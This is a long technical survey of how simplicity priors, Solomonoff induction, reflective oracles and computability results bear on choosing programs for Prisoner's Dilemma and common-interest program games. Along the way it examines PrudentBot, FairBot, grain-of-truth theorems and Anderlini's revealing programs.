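- Legg–Hutter intelligence measures a policy by its average reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if both use the same prior. If AIXI uses a different one, its score can be within ε of the lowest possible. Every computable policy comes within ε of the highest score under some universal prior.
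- Every policy is Pareto optimal over the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one.

To prove the last result, Leike and Hutter build "buddy environments", which reward one policy and punish its rivals. ServantOfX does the same in a program game, except that it responds to a program's text rather than its behaviour. Leike and Hutter's theorems are about an agent that acts repeatedly and don't automatically apply to program games, but the machine that favours X has the same effect in one round.

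Leike and Hutter also calculate how far their dogmatic machines are from an ordinary one. The dogmatic machine needs at most about log₂(1/ε) extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, which is about 10 bits for ε = 0.001. To run the dogmatic machine's programs, the ordinary machine needs at most about as many extra bits as it takes to describe the ordinary machine, the policy and ε. A prior that is dogmatic about a simple policy, such as doing nothing, is therefore not very far from an ordinary prior in either direction.

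### Why prediction recovers and a single choice does not

Changing the machine harms prediction far less. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, shows that if an n-bit program makes the universal machine behave like the true source of some data, the predictor's total excess loss is less than n bits, no matter how long the data is. According to Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, Solomonoff's central result is that the predictions converge rapidly to those of the true source if that source is computable.

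A worse machine only adds a constant to n. If the source takes 300 bits on one machine and another machine needs a 500-bit interpreter, the limit on total extra loss rises from 300 bits to 800. Over a million predictions, 800 bits is an average of at most 0.0008 bits of extra loss per prediction (own calculation).

That limit does not help a designer who makes only one choice. Leike and Hutter make the same point about a predictor that faces m predictions. If the shortest program for the sequence is longer than m bits, the predictor is not guaranteed to make fewer than m errors. Young notes that arbitrarily poor decisions do not contradict Solomonoff's guarantees, because the error bounds are finite but can be arbitrarily large.

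Suppose a designer watches a series of counterparts from one unknown source, and the machine rigged to favour X prints ServantOfX over and over on inputs beginning with 0 or 10. The first counterpart that is not ServantOfX rules out all of those inputs. The inputs beginning with 11 remain, with the same relative weights as on the original machine, so the rigged machine's predictions then match the original machine's exactly (own calculation). But this correction comes too late for a designer who submits X before seeing any counterpart.

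AIXI may never recover from a dogmatic prior, because it avoids the actions it expects to be punished for and so never learns that no punishment would follow. A designer who plays many games and can read each counterpart's code afterwards doesn't have this problem, because the code is visible whatever the designer submitted. Leike and Hutter mention that AIXI succeeds at predicting sequences if it cares only about the next reward, since threats about the future cannot deter it. Caring only about the next reward would not help the designer, because ServantOfX punishes other programs in the same round.

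### Restricting the choice to natural machines

The obvious response is to exclude rigged machines and use only ordinary programming languages. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) suggests looking for natural programming languages whose output distributions converge, so that the constants between them stay small. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a scheme for encoding other machines, and argues that an encoding is easier to defend as natural than a machine is.

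A more precise version would accept a machine only if it and some standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program. Leike and Hutter object that this just moves the choice to the standard machine. The rule also would not exclude every rigged machine. It would exclude one that favours a long, arbitrary program, but ServantOfX is short if X is DefectBot, so the rule might accept a machine that favours DefectBot.

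*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) reports that Solomonoff found an objective universal device but dismissed it because it contained no prior information, which he considered necessary. The paper instead proposes using the universe as the reference machine and measuring a message's complexity by the volume of the smallest machine that can compute it. It is hard to see how a designer could measure that volume for PrudentBot.

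Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, accept that the choice of reference machine depends on the observer. They give a fixed universal machine access to everything the observer already has, including code, data and interpreters for every known language. A short program can then fetch any of these by address, so the initial choice of fixed machine matters little. They prove that another predictor can beat the resulting predictor by more than a fixed constant only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data.

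For a program game, this would give the programs in the literature short descriptions. Suppose a machine reads one bit and behaves like the toy code if the bit is 0. If the bit is 1, it reads five more bits and prints one of 32 published programs, including the five in the toy code. CooperateBot's weight falls from 128 times that of second-order CooperateBot to about 5 times. Against the five programs alone, PrudentBot averages 2.84, DefectBot 2.52 and FairBot 2.24. PrudentBot's lead over DefectBot is about ten times as large as before, because FairBot and PrudentBot are no longer rare (own calculation).

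Ebtekar and colleagues' proposal therefore replaces the question of which machine to use with the question of whose knowledge to assume. The second question seems easier to answer, at least when the counterpart's author has probably read the same papers as the designer. If nobody designed the counterpart, there is no reason to think that a program is more likely because it appears on a list of published programs.

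### Averaging over machines

A designer who cannot decide on one machine could take a weighted average of the priors from all of them, but would then have to choose the weights instead. Young proves that any weighted average that gives every universal machine a positive weight is itself the Solomonoff prior of some universal machine, provided the weights can be approximated from below. The converse also holds, so even the prior of the machine that favours X is an average of this kind.

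Averaging over machines helps when there is data to learn from. Young's method gives more weight to machines that predicted past data well, and its average excess loss per item tends to zero as the data grows. The LessWrong and Manifold contests together supply 63 programs. If the right distribution has a starting weight of 2^-300, the guarantee allows nearly 5 bits of excess loss per program (own calculation), which is still too loose for a designer to rely on.

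Müller tried to find weights for the machines that did not depend on anyone's choice. The idea was that an unnatural machine should be hard for other machines to imitate. The machine with the million random bits fits this description. An ordinary machine needs the whole string to imitate it, while the random-bit machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single 1.

Müller turned this into a random walk. After a universal machine reads one random bit, it behaves like some other machine, and the walk moves to that machine. If one of the two bits would lead to a non-universal machine, the walk takes the other. If the walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent at each machine would be a natural weight for that machine.

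The random walk between universal machines has no stable pattern, because it can leave a machine and never return. Müller constructs a sequence of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, in which M_i turns into M_{i+1} with probability 1 − 2^−i, so the first step has probability 1/2 and the second 3/4. The chance of following this sequence forever is at least the product of all these probabilities, about 0.29. Müller compares the sequence to a computer virus.

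The failure has a more general reason. If we apply the same computable relabelling to the output of every machine, so that each text swaps places with another, the machines still imitate one another as before. A stable distribution would therefore have to give a text the same probability as every text it can be relabelled as. There are infinitely many of these, so the probability would have to be zero. Müller shows that some restricted sets of machines do have a stable distribution, but relabelling such a set produces another that is just as good. He concludes that any attempt to remove the dependence on the machine completely will run into the same ambiguity.

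Relabelling the toy code so that CooperateBot and second-order CooperateBot swap texts also swaps their weights, and FairBot then beats PrudentBot (own calculation). A designer can reasonably reject the relabelled machine because CooperateBot's text really is shorter, but Müller's method was supposed to make such judgements unnecessary.

### Choosing a program that does well under many machines

*Realism about the external world* (2026) describes how algorithmic information theorists usually rely only on results that hold for every universal machine. A designer could copy this by calculating the most each submission could fall short of the best one across all machines, then choosing the submission for which this maximum is smallest.

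If every universal machine is allowed, this rule does little to narrow the choice. For any submission, some machine puts almost all of the weight on the servant of a different program, one that defects against its servant. That program earns nearly 5 and the submission earns at most about 1, so the maximum shortfall is at least 4 for every submission. An unexploitable program always earns at least 1, so its shortfall never exceeds 4, while CooperateBot's can be nearly 5. The rule therefore favours unexploitable programs, but it ranks PrudentBot, FairBot and DefectBot equally (own calculation).

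It becomes more useful with a limited set of machines. The table covers the toy code, the version with 32 published programs, and an extreme case in which CooperateBot and DefectBot have such long descriptions that they get almost no weight. Each column gives the average payoff against the five programs (own calculation).

| Submission | Toy code | With 32 published programs | Constant programs very rare | Maximum shortfall |
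|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrudentBot | 2.99 | 2.84 | 2.62 | 0.38 |
| FairBot | 2.02 | 2.24 | 3.00 | 0.97 |
| Second-order CooperateBot | 2.02 | 2.09 | 2.90 | 0.97 |
| CooperateBot | 1.53 | 1.63 | 2.86 | 1.47 |
| DefectBot | 2.96 | 2.52 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

PrudentBot has the smallest maximum shortfall, and DefectBot, which almost matches it under the toy code, has the largest. This is a better argument for PrudentBot than its 0.03-point lead under the toy code, although the argument still requires choosing a set of machines.

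Of the three cases, FairBot wins only in the extreme one, and it is hard to think of a natural programming language in which "always cooperate" takes a long description. A designer unsure whether the extreme case or the toy code applies should submit FairBot instead of PrudentBot only if the extreme case seems at least 72% likely (own calculation).

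## When the counterpart reasons the same way

So far the counterpart has been a given program, whether a person wrote it or some simpler process produced it. But its author may have reasoned as the designer does, by putting a simplicity prior over possible counterparts and looking for the submission with the highest expected payoff. The designer then has to predict the result of a calculation that depends on what the designer will submit.

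In the toy code, an author with the same weights also submits PrudentBot, one of the five programs the designer has already considered. PrudentBot earns 3 against itself and no program earns more than that against it, so learning how the other author thinks gives the designer no reason to change (own calculation). But a prior over a larger set of strategies may not include the best reply to itself.

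### A prior that contains its own best reply

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied games that the same players repeat forever. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, updates them after every round, and always plays a best reply to those beliefs. They assumed that each player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning some positive probability, however small, on the strategies the others actually use. They proved that the players then learn to predict each other and end up playing almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by switching strategy alone.

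*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) retells a small case from Kalai and Lehrer in which the condition holds. The game is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and each strategy on the list cooperates until some round t or until the opponent defects, then defects forever. A player who believes the opponent uses one of these strategies should cooperate until the opponent seems likely enough to defect soon, and then defect first. That plan is also on the list, whatever probabilities the player initially assigned to the opponent's strategies.

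For example, suppose a player values each round at 90% of the one before and is sure the opponent will cooperate now. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the player does better to wait at least one more round before defecting if the chance that the opponent defects next round is below 44% (own calculation).

According to *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016), two such players either both cooperate forever or both defect forever from some round on. Adding tit-for-tat to the list breaks the condition, because after both players have defected, it can be better to cooperate again in case the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, and no strategy on the list does that.

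Adding the missing strategy usually doesn't solve the problem, because the longer list has a new best reply, which is usually missing too (Future of Humanity Institute, 2016, summarizing the same paper). With two players, each addition to one player's list changes that player's best reply, which the other player's list must then contain. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that needs no further additions.

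### Best replies that no program can carry out

A natural candidate is the set of all computable strategies, weighted by the Solomonoff prior. However, the best reply to this mixture is generally uncomputable, so it falls outside the set.

AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent, considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Meulemans and colleagues point out that AIXI's own choices cannot be approximated in this way, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is not among those it considers. Two AIXIs that interact are therefore not guaranteed to learn to predict each other or to approach an equilibrium.

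A player may be unable to play a best reply even to a single known opponent. Every strategy that a finite state machine can play, like those in Wolfram's tournament, has a best reply that a finite state machine can play. A Turing machine, the general model of a computer, can always work out which reply that is, but there may be no finite state machine that can. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (Nachbar and Zame, 1996) shows that letting the players use any Turing machine does not remove the difficulty. In a large class of repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, some strategies that a Turing machine can play have no best reply that a Turing machine can play.

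Against some opponents, no program is a best reply. For example, an opponent could treat the player's move in round n as an answer to a question about the nth program on some list. Cooperating is right if that program eventually prints 0, defecting is right if it prints 1, and either is right if it prints nothing. The opponent runs the listed programs a little longer each round and defects forever once it finds a wrong answer. If its other moves compensate for any difference between what the two answers earn, a best reply must never answer wrongly. But any program that supplies the answers will get one wrong, because the list includes a second program that runs the first, finds the first's answer about the second, and prints whichever number makes that answer wrong.

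### Why learning and playing well can conflict

Nachbar later published results, in 1997 and 2005, about players who must both learn to predict each other and reply well to what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues summarise them as four conditions that no set of strategies can satisfy at once:

- Each player learns to predict the others' moves.
- The set stays the same under simple changes, such as swapping the names of two moves.
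- For every strategy in the set that randomises, there is a deterministic one in the set that only ever makes moves the randomising strategy makes with more than some fixed probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best reply within the set.

The conflict is easiest to see in matching pennies. Suppose both players are deterministic and have learned to predict each other perfectly. The player who is about to lose would gain by switching, which would make the other's prediction wrong. Both players can be unpredictable and rational only if they toss coins, and a player who maximises expected payoff has a reason to toss a coin only when both moves are worth exactly the same.

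Foster and Young turned this last point into a separate impossibility result in 2001. If the payoffs include small random amounts drawn from a continuous range, exact ties have probability zero, so rational players do not randomise. They must then either fail to predict each other or fail to act on their predictions.

These results are less discouraging for the Prisoner's Dilemma than they sound. Nachbar's theorem, as Wyeth and colleagues state it, assumes that no player has a move that is at least as good as every alternative, whatever the opponent does. Defection is such a move in the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, so the theorem does not apply. The list of strategies that cooperate until round t shows that a grain of truth is possible in this game. The difficulty is finding a set that also contains strategies such as tit-for-tat.

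### An oracle that can answer questions about its own users

The repair gives every player access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. A halting oracle, which determines whether a given program ever stops, is not enough because it only answers questions about programs without an oracle. A player with access to it could also find out what another player predicts and do the opposite.

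Fallenstein and colleagues introduced a different device, the reflective oracle, in 2015. It answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle, and it avoids contradictions by sometimes answering at random:

1. A question consists of a machine T, an input x and a fraction p. It asks whether T, run on x with access to this oracle, prints 1 with probability greater than p.
2. If the probability is greater than p, the oracle must say yes. If T prints 0 with probability greater than 1 − p, it must say no.
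3. In every other case the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. This happens when the probability is exactly p, and it can happen when T sometimes prints nothing.

Suppose T queries an oracle on whether T will print 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle returns yes with probability r, T prints 1 with probability 1 − r. If r is below 1/2, T prints 1 more than half the time, so the oracle should always return yes, which makes r equal to 1. If r is above 1/2, the same reasoning makes r equal to 0. The only consistent value of r is 1/2, so the oracle's answer must be a fair coin toss.

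Leike and colleagues showed that an ordinary program can approximate a reflective oracle. The program guesses answers to the first k questions, rounded to multiples of 2^−k, and tests them by running each machine for k steps. It then moves on to k + 1 questions, revising earlier guesses if no extension works. The guesses eventually settle on a reflective oracle, but no one can tell when they have settled.

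The theorem of Leike and colleagues concerns the class of all environments that machines with one such oracle can produce. A player's environment includes the game and the other players. The player puts a prior on this class, such as the Solomonoff prior over the machines, and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Leike and colleagues call this player Bayes-optimal.

The class contains Bayes-optimal players because the weighted mixture of all its environments is itself an environment in the class, and because a machine with the oracle can choose between two actions with one query. Suppose cooperating is worth 0.6 and defecting 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The player builds a machine that prints 1 with probability (0.6 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.55 and asks the oracle whether that probability exceeds 1/2. The oracle answers yes, so the player cooperates. If the two actions are worth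 the same, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, but either action is then optimal.

These ties also explain how the construction avoids the impossibility results. Wyeth and colleagues describe a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for the tth machine's move and makes the other move. This strategy therefore differs from every deterministic strategy in the class in at least one round, which violates Nachbar's third condition. Foster and Young's argument fails because the class does not include payoffs changed by arbitrary real numbers, and because the oracle's answers can give two moves exactly the same value.

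All of this requires the players to share one oracle, and a small program game shows why that matters. Take a program that cooperates if the oracle assigns a probability greater than 1/2 to the counterpart cooperating. When two copies meet, three outcomes are consistent: both always cooperate, both always defect, or both toss a fair coin. Which one happens depends on the oracle. If the players had different oracles, one might cooperate and get 0 while the other defected and got 5 (own calculation). Two FairBots with long enough proof searches don't have this problem, because Löb's theorem implies that both cooperate.

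Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that a shared oracle is hard to justify. They speculate that it might be a reasonable model for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

### Acting on the whole prior or on one sampled hypothesis

A grain of truth does not always lead to an equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues prove that it does for Bayes-optimal players in a repeated game with computable payoffs, if each player knows their own payoffs, sees the others' moves, and holds separate beliefs about each opponent. They also prove that these players need not know the others are Bayesian, which Leike and colleagues had thought necessary.

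Bayes-optimal players who don't know the game can keep using strategies they could improve on. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies, where the winner of a round gets 1 and the loser 0. The first player, who wins when the pennies match, repeats heads, heads, tails, while the second always plays heads. The first averages 2/3 per round and the second 1/3. Either could win every round, the first by always playing heads or the second by repeating tails, tails, heads. But both have dogmatic priors of the kind Leike and Hutter constructed, so neither ever changes its pattern.

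Players who use Thompson sampling escape this trap. Such a player draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It keeps to that policy long enough to cover most of the future it cares about, then updates its beliefs and draws again. Because it sometimes acts on a hypothesis it considers unlikely, it tries actions that a Bayes-optimal player would avoid. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players do this, the probability that each is playing within ε of its best reply tends to 1, for any ε above zero. The theorem has several conditions:

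- Machines with the same reflective oracle can produce the game and all the players.
- Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and there are finitely many possible moves and observations.
- Later rewards count for less, by amounts a program can compute.
- The prior's weights add up to exactly 1, and a machine with the oracle can compute them to any desired precision.

Wyeth and colleagues added the last condition because a player cannot reliably draw a hypothesis from weights that add up to less than 1. The Solomonoff prior's weights add up to less than 1, so the proof does not cover a player who samples from it directly. Weighting programs by length satisfies the condition if the language has no gaps (own calculation).

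The equilibrium covers only situations that arise in play, so players may still have wrong beliefs about what would happen after moves that nobody makes. Players can also reach an equilibrium without cooperating. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that two Thompson samplers may not end up cooperating in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance.

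### Agents that treat their own moves as evidence

Meulemans and colleagues use an embedded agent, which has beliefs about whole universes. Each universe specifies what the agent does as well as what everything else does, so the agent predicts its own moves along with everyone else's and learns from both. The players described so far instead have beliefs about an environment and treat their own moves as separate from it.

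If the agent thinks its opponent may be a copy of itself, its own decision to cooperate is evidence that the opponent is cooperating too. The agent then picks the action with the highest expected payoff given that it takes that action, a rule called evidential decision theory. The main rival, causal decision theory, counts only what an action causes, and one player's simultaneous move does not cause the other's. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, causal decision theory recommends defecting and evidential decision theory recommends cooperating.

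Meulemans and colleagues define an equilibrium concept for embedded agents, the subjective embedded equilibrium. Each agent plays a best reply to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its moves correlate with the opponent's, and what happens never contradicts those beliefs. They prove that embedded agents in a repeated game get arbitrarily close to such an equilibrium if their priors contain a grain of truth and rule out no possible history. If an agent believes its policy is unrelated to its opponent's, the concept reduces to the ordinary equilibrium.

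In the paper's main example of cooperation, two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, but each cares only about the current round. Each gets 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting against a cooperator, and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Each agent assigns probability α to its opponent being an exact copy of it, and 1 − α to the opponent's policy being drawn independently from the same distribution as its own. The agents are in fact copies and break ties the same way, so they always make the same move, but neither knows this at the start.

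Suppose both agents have defected for k rounds. Let α be the prior probability that the opponent is a copy, and m the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy defects k times in a row against a defector. This history has probability m if the opponent is a copy, because one draw determines both agents' moves, and m² if their policies were drawn independently. The odds in favour of a copy are then α to (1 − α)m. An agent with these payoffs cooperates once a copy is more likely than not, that is, when α is greater than m/(1 + m). As the rounds go by, m falls, so a smaller α is enough for cooperation.

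The next table applies this to an invented prior (own calculation). Half of all policies always defect. The other half start by defecting or cooperating with equal probability, and in each later round half of those that have defected so far switch to cooperation.

| Round | m before the round | α must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | 0.36 |
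| In the limit | 0.5 | 0.33 |

An agent with α = 0.4 defects twice and cooperates from the third round on. With α = 0.3 it defects forever. Permanent defection is also a subjective embedded equilibrium, so the convergence theorem does not imply cooperation rather than defection. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating is better for the agent only if the probability that its opponent is a copy exceeds a threshold between 1/3 and 1/2. The threshold is higher if an independent opponent is more likely to cooperate, because the agent then gains more by defecting (own calculation).

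Cooperation in this example therefore depends on evidential reasoning, on the two agents being copies with the same prior, and on a large enough α. Meulemans and colleagues defend a large α on grounds of simplicity, since describing a universe with two identical agents takes about half as many bits as describing one with two different agents of similar complexity. They also prove that under a Solomonoff prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

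But some information may not be enough for cooperation. A language might describe a pair of players with a marker followed by one program if they are copies, or two programs if they are not. If the marker for copies takes one bit, α is 1/2, and the agents in the table cooperate from the second round. If it takes two bits, α is 1/4 and they never cooperate (own calculation). The outcome again depends on the reference machine.

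For the general case, Meulemans and colleagues still need a prior that contains agents like their own. They extend reflective oracles to embedded agents and also construct an alternative, a universal predictor that the programs it predicts can query. Both constructions satisfy the grain of truth condition, but neither determines how large α should be.

### Choosing a fixed program once

Most of these difficulties are different for a designer who submits one program for one game. The other author may have chosen a program by guessing or by an uncomputable procedure, but the program is still a finite text. A prior that weights programs by length gives every text some weight, so it contains a grain of truth.

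Nachbar and Zame's result doesn't apply either, because it depends on the game having infinitely many rounds. Against one known deterministic program in a one-shot program game, the only possible payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, so some program earns the highest available payoff and is a best reply (own calculation). Against a whole prior, the designer may have to settle for a program that is close to optimal. The problem returns if the submission has to work out its best reply during the game, because the counterpart may be trying to do the same.

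The convergence theorems do not help the designer, because they depend on repeated play. If both designers submit DefectBot because it averages 2.96 under the toy weights, each earns 1 and has no second game in which to choose differently.

The embedded agents' reasoning is more useful here, though the designer has to apply it when choosing which program to submit. A program that can read its counterpart's code can check whether it faces a copy. But the designer does not know whether the other designer thinks similarly enough to submit the same program.

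Suppose the designer assigns a 5% probability to the counterpart reasoning the same way and submitting the same program, and uses the toy weights otherwise. Two PrudentBots earn 3 points each and two DefectBots earn 1 each, so PrudentBot's lead over DefectBot grows from 0.03 to about 0.13 points. A designer who rejects evidential reasoning would treat the other author's choice as fixed. PrudentBot then earns 2 points more than DefectBot if the other author submitted PrudentBot, and the same as DefectBot if they submitted DefectBot (own calculation). PrudentBot is therefore a better choice than DefectBot under both ways of reasoning, provided its proof searches succeed.

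If two authors are each certain that the other will submit DefectBot, both are right to submit DefectBot, and their beliefs turn out to be true. This result requires certainty, which a simplicity prior rules out because it always gives some weight to FairBot and PrudentBot. In the toy code, that weight is enough to put PrudentBot ahead of the other four programs.

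## When a broad distribution over programs selects the efficient outcome

Giving other programs a small probability can have a larger effect in a different class of games. Economists have proved that if each player in these games gives a small probability to a broad enough range of programs, the worse equilibria disappear and both players get their best payoff.

### A game with one message

The result concerns common interest games, in which one pair of payoffs is strictly better for both players than every other pair. In an example from *Communication, Computability and Common Interest Games* (Anderlini, 1995), two players each choose α or β. Each earns 3 if both choose α, 2 if both choose β, and 0 if their choices differ. Both choosing β is an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone earns 0.

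In Anderlini's model, each player submits a program that sends one whole number as a message, sees the other program's message, and then chooses an action. The programs cannot read each other's code, and their messages need not be true. Communication alone doesn't remove the bad equilibrium, because if both programs ignore messages and play β, neither player gains by sending something else.

Anderlini therefore adds some uncertainty. Each player expects to meet the other's equilibrium program with probability 1 − ε and a program drawn from some distribution with probability ε. In an equilibrium, each player's program is a best reply to this mixture. Anderlini proves that there is a set of programs, R*, such that if ε is small enough and both distributions give every program in R* positive probability, then every equilibrium gives both players the efficient payoff, here 3. The distributions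 may also contain many programs that play β, as long as they meet some computability conditions.

### How a cooperative program stands out

The proof uses a program that always plays α and chooses its message so that the counterpart will believe it. Call it the revealing program. It works in four steps:

1. It lists the non-cooperative programs in its player's distribution, meaning those that fail to play α after at least one message. It stops when the ones it has not listed are together less likely than itself.
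2. It runs every listed program to find out what message that program sends.
3. It adds up all these messages and the message of the player's equilibrium program, adds 1, and sends the total. The total is larger than any of the individual messages.
4. It plays α, whatever the counterpart's message was.

A counterpart that receives this message can rule out the equilibrium program and every listed program. Suppose the distribution gives the revealing program a probability of 1/1000. The remaining non-cooperative programs have a total probability below 1/1000, so by Bayes' rule the sender is more likely than not to play α. The counterpart's best reply is α if the sender plays α with probability above 2/5, so the counterpart plays α (own calculation). The value of ε doesn't affect this step because it multiplies both probabilities equally.

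Some games require stronger evidence. If playing α against β lost 7 points instead of earning 0, the counterpart would need to be 75% sure, so the revealing program would have to keep running until the unlisted programs were less than a third as likely as itself (own calculation). Anderlini notes that a riskier efficient outcome requires a longer computation.

The revealing program only has to be available, and nobody has to submit it. A player in a supposed inefficient equilibrium could switch to it and earn almost 3, so the outcome would not be an equilibrium.

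One concern is that an imitator could send the same message and then play β. To copy the message, the imitator would have to run the revealing program. If the imitator were on the list, the revealing program would also run the imitator, and neither would halt. But the list contains only programs that halt, so any imitator must be unlisted, and unlisted programs are too unlikely to make the signal unreliable (own calculation).

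### A program that uses its own probability

The first step compares other programs' probabilities with the revealing program's own. The revealing program's probability depends on its text, which its author cannot finish without knowing what the program will compare.

Anderlini starts with a routine that takes a program's code number as an input and uses that program's probability. Its other inputs are the equilibrium program's message, the required degree of certainty, and three programs that describe the distribution. One of these calculates individual probabilities, one lists the non-cooperative programs, and one approximates their total probability. A fixed-point theorem from computability theory then guarantees a version of the routine that uses its own code number, the same kind of self-reference that lets a quine print its own text.

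R* contains one such version for every setting of the five inputs, so a single set works for every distribution that meets the conditions. Some settings describe no distribution, and R* includes programs built from them that never halt.

### How small ε must be

Let e be the best payoff, H the second best and L the worst. A player who switches to the revealing program earns at least (1 − ε)e + εL. A player in an inefficient equilibrium earns at most (1 − ε)H + εe. Switching is better if

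ε < (e − H) / (2e − H − L)

With payoffs of 3, 2 and 0, this gives 1/4. But the formula also includes L, the payoff for never halting, which Anderlini assumes is strictly worse than some halting program's payoff against every opponent. Every halting program earns 0 against some opponent, so L must be negative and the bound is below 1/4. It is 1/5 if L is −1 and 1/10 if L is −6 (own calculation).

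This is stricter than necessary. The revealing program always halts, and so do the equilibrium programs, because never halting is dominated. None of these programs can therefore receive the penalty. If a program that meets a non-halting counterpart earns between 0 and 3, the argument holds for every ε below 1/4 (own calculation).

Even so, the theorem requires each player to be at least 75% sure which program the other will submit, which is much more than the designer in earlier sections knew. A designer whose whole belief is a simplicity prior has ε = 1, so the theorem does not apply.

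### Which distributions qualify

Anderlini requires a program that can calculate the probability of each program in the distribution. There must also be programs that can list the non-cooperative programs in the distribution and, separately, the rest. Every program in the distribution must either halt on all inputs or halt on none.

The Solomonoff prior fails the first condition because it can only be approximated from below. Anderlini shows that every qualifying distribution omits infinitely many non-cooperative programs and infinitely many of the other allowed programs, because no program can list all of either kind.

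A length weighting can qualify if it covers a suitable set of programs. Suppose the language has self-delimiting programs whose weights add up to 1. The set could include R*, whose members follow an easily recognised template, and some of the programs without unbounded loops. A program without unbounded loops joins the set if a search limited by the program's length finds either a message after which it plays β or a proof that it always plays α. The length of a text then determines its weight, and a computer can calculate the total weight as precisely as necessary (own calculation). Exact probabilities are not essential, since an earlier version of Anderlini's analysis used approximate ones.

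Under a length weighting, a single unlisted program as short as the revealing program would be at least as likely as that program. The revealing program must therefore list and run every non-cooperative program in the set up to its own length. If that length is 1,000 bits, no computer could finish the computation. The counterpart must also respond correctly to a message that the revealing program had only about an ε · 2^−1000 chance of sending (own calculation).

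Anderlini proves that an equilibrium exists by choosing distributions that contain only programs in R*, none of which ever plays β. For other distributions, such as a designer's own length weighting, the theorem implies that any equilibrium is efficient, but not that one exists. One may not exist because, as in the grain of truth problem, the best reply to a broad mixture may not be a program.

### Signalling through the game itself

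Players who meet repeatedly can signal with their moves instead of messages. Anderlini and Sabourian (1995), in *Cooperation and Effective Computability*, prove a similar theorem for two players who repeat a common interest game forever and care only about their long-run average payoff. The first million rounds don't affect that average, so players can use them to signal without lowering their payoffs.

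In each round, the revealing program now runs one non-cooperative program on the history so far and plays a different action from the one that program would play. Once it has distinguished itself from enough of these programs, it plays the cooperative action forever. If the game has only two actions, the program may have to play the cooperative action before it has finished signaling. It therefore signals only in odd rounds and plays the non-cooperative action in even rounds, so that two cooperative actions in a row mark the end of the signal.

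The repeated-game result is slightly weaker. In the one-round game, equilibrium payoffs are exactly efficient once ε is small enough, because any other outcome lowers payoffs by a fixed amount. In the repeated game, payoffs only approach efficiency as ε shrinks, because players may fail to cooperate in a small share of rounds.

*Cooperation and Computability in N-Player Games* (Anderlini and Sabourian, 1997) extends the result to any finite number of players, who take turns to signal. Once everyone else has signalled, the last player's best reply is to cooperate. The second-to-last player can foresee this and so has a reason to signal. The same reasoning works back to the first player. The result fails with infinitely many players because there is no last player to start from.

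Anderlini and Sabourian also admit that choosing the best program may be a task that no program can perform. They therefore prefer to interpret their equilibria as the end points of learning or evolution rather than as people's choices. A designer who has to choose once can't rely on that interpretation.

### Friendly programs and their alter egos

The theorems of Anderlini and Sabourian require only that certain programs have positive probability, however small. *Cooperation and Punishment* (Evans and Thomas, 2000) shows that when any strategy is allowed, no collection of merely friendly strategies can guarantee efficiency in this way.

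Their proof pairs each strategy s in the distribution with an "alter ego" that behaves exactly like s while the counterpart follows the plan of some inefficient equilibrium, and punishes forever if the counterpart departs from it. If the alter ego is nine times as likely as s, the counterpart can never become more than 10% sure that it faces s without departing from the plan.

One of their examples adds a punishing action, γ, to the game with payoffs of 3, 2 and 0. A player facing γ always earns 0, while the punisher earns 1, or 0 if both play γ. In the inefficient equilibrium, both players choose β and switch to γ forever if the other does anything else. If one of them meets an opponent that plays α in every round, punishing it earns 1 per round. Switching to α would earn 3 against a true cooperator but 0 against an alter ego, or 0.3 on average with the odds above, so the player keeps punishing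 (own calculation).

Giving shorter programs more weight would make this construction harder. The alter ego's text normally has to contain the text of s plus some extra code. If the extra code takes 10 bits, s is about 1,000 times as likely as its alter ego, and switching to α earns about 2.997 per round (own calculation). Evans and Thomas's theorem still stands, because it concerns what the presence of a strategy guarantees under every possible weighting. None of these papers uses the possibility that simple programs are more likely than complicated copies of them.

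Evans and Thomas then examine why Anderlini and Sabourian reach the opposite conclusion. That conclusion depends on banning programs that halt after some histories and run forever after others. Some alter egos are of this kind, and a revealing program can get stuck trying to simulate one. Restricting players to computable strategies isn't enough, because alter egos can be computable too.

In *Cooperation and non-halting strategies*, Anderlini and Sabourian (1999) called an earlier draft of this criticism misleading. They changed their set-up extensively and showed that it still selects cooperation when such programs are allowed. In their 2000 version, Evans and Thomas still object to any restriction that excludes alter egos, since each is only a small modification of a program the theory already permits. This objection seems fair for a theory that claims to allow very broad beliefs.

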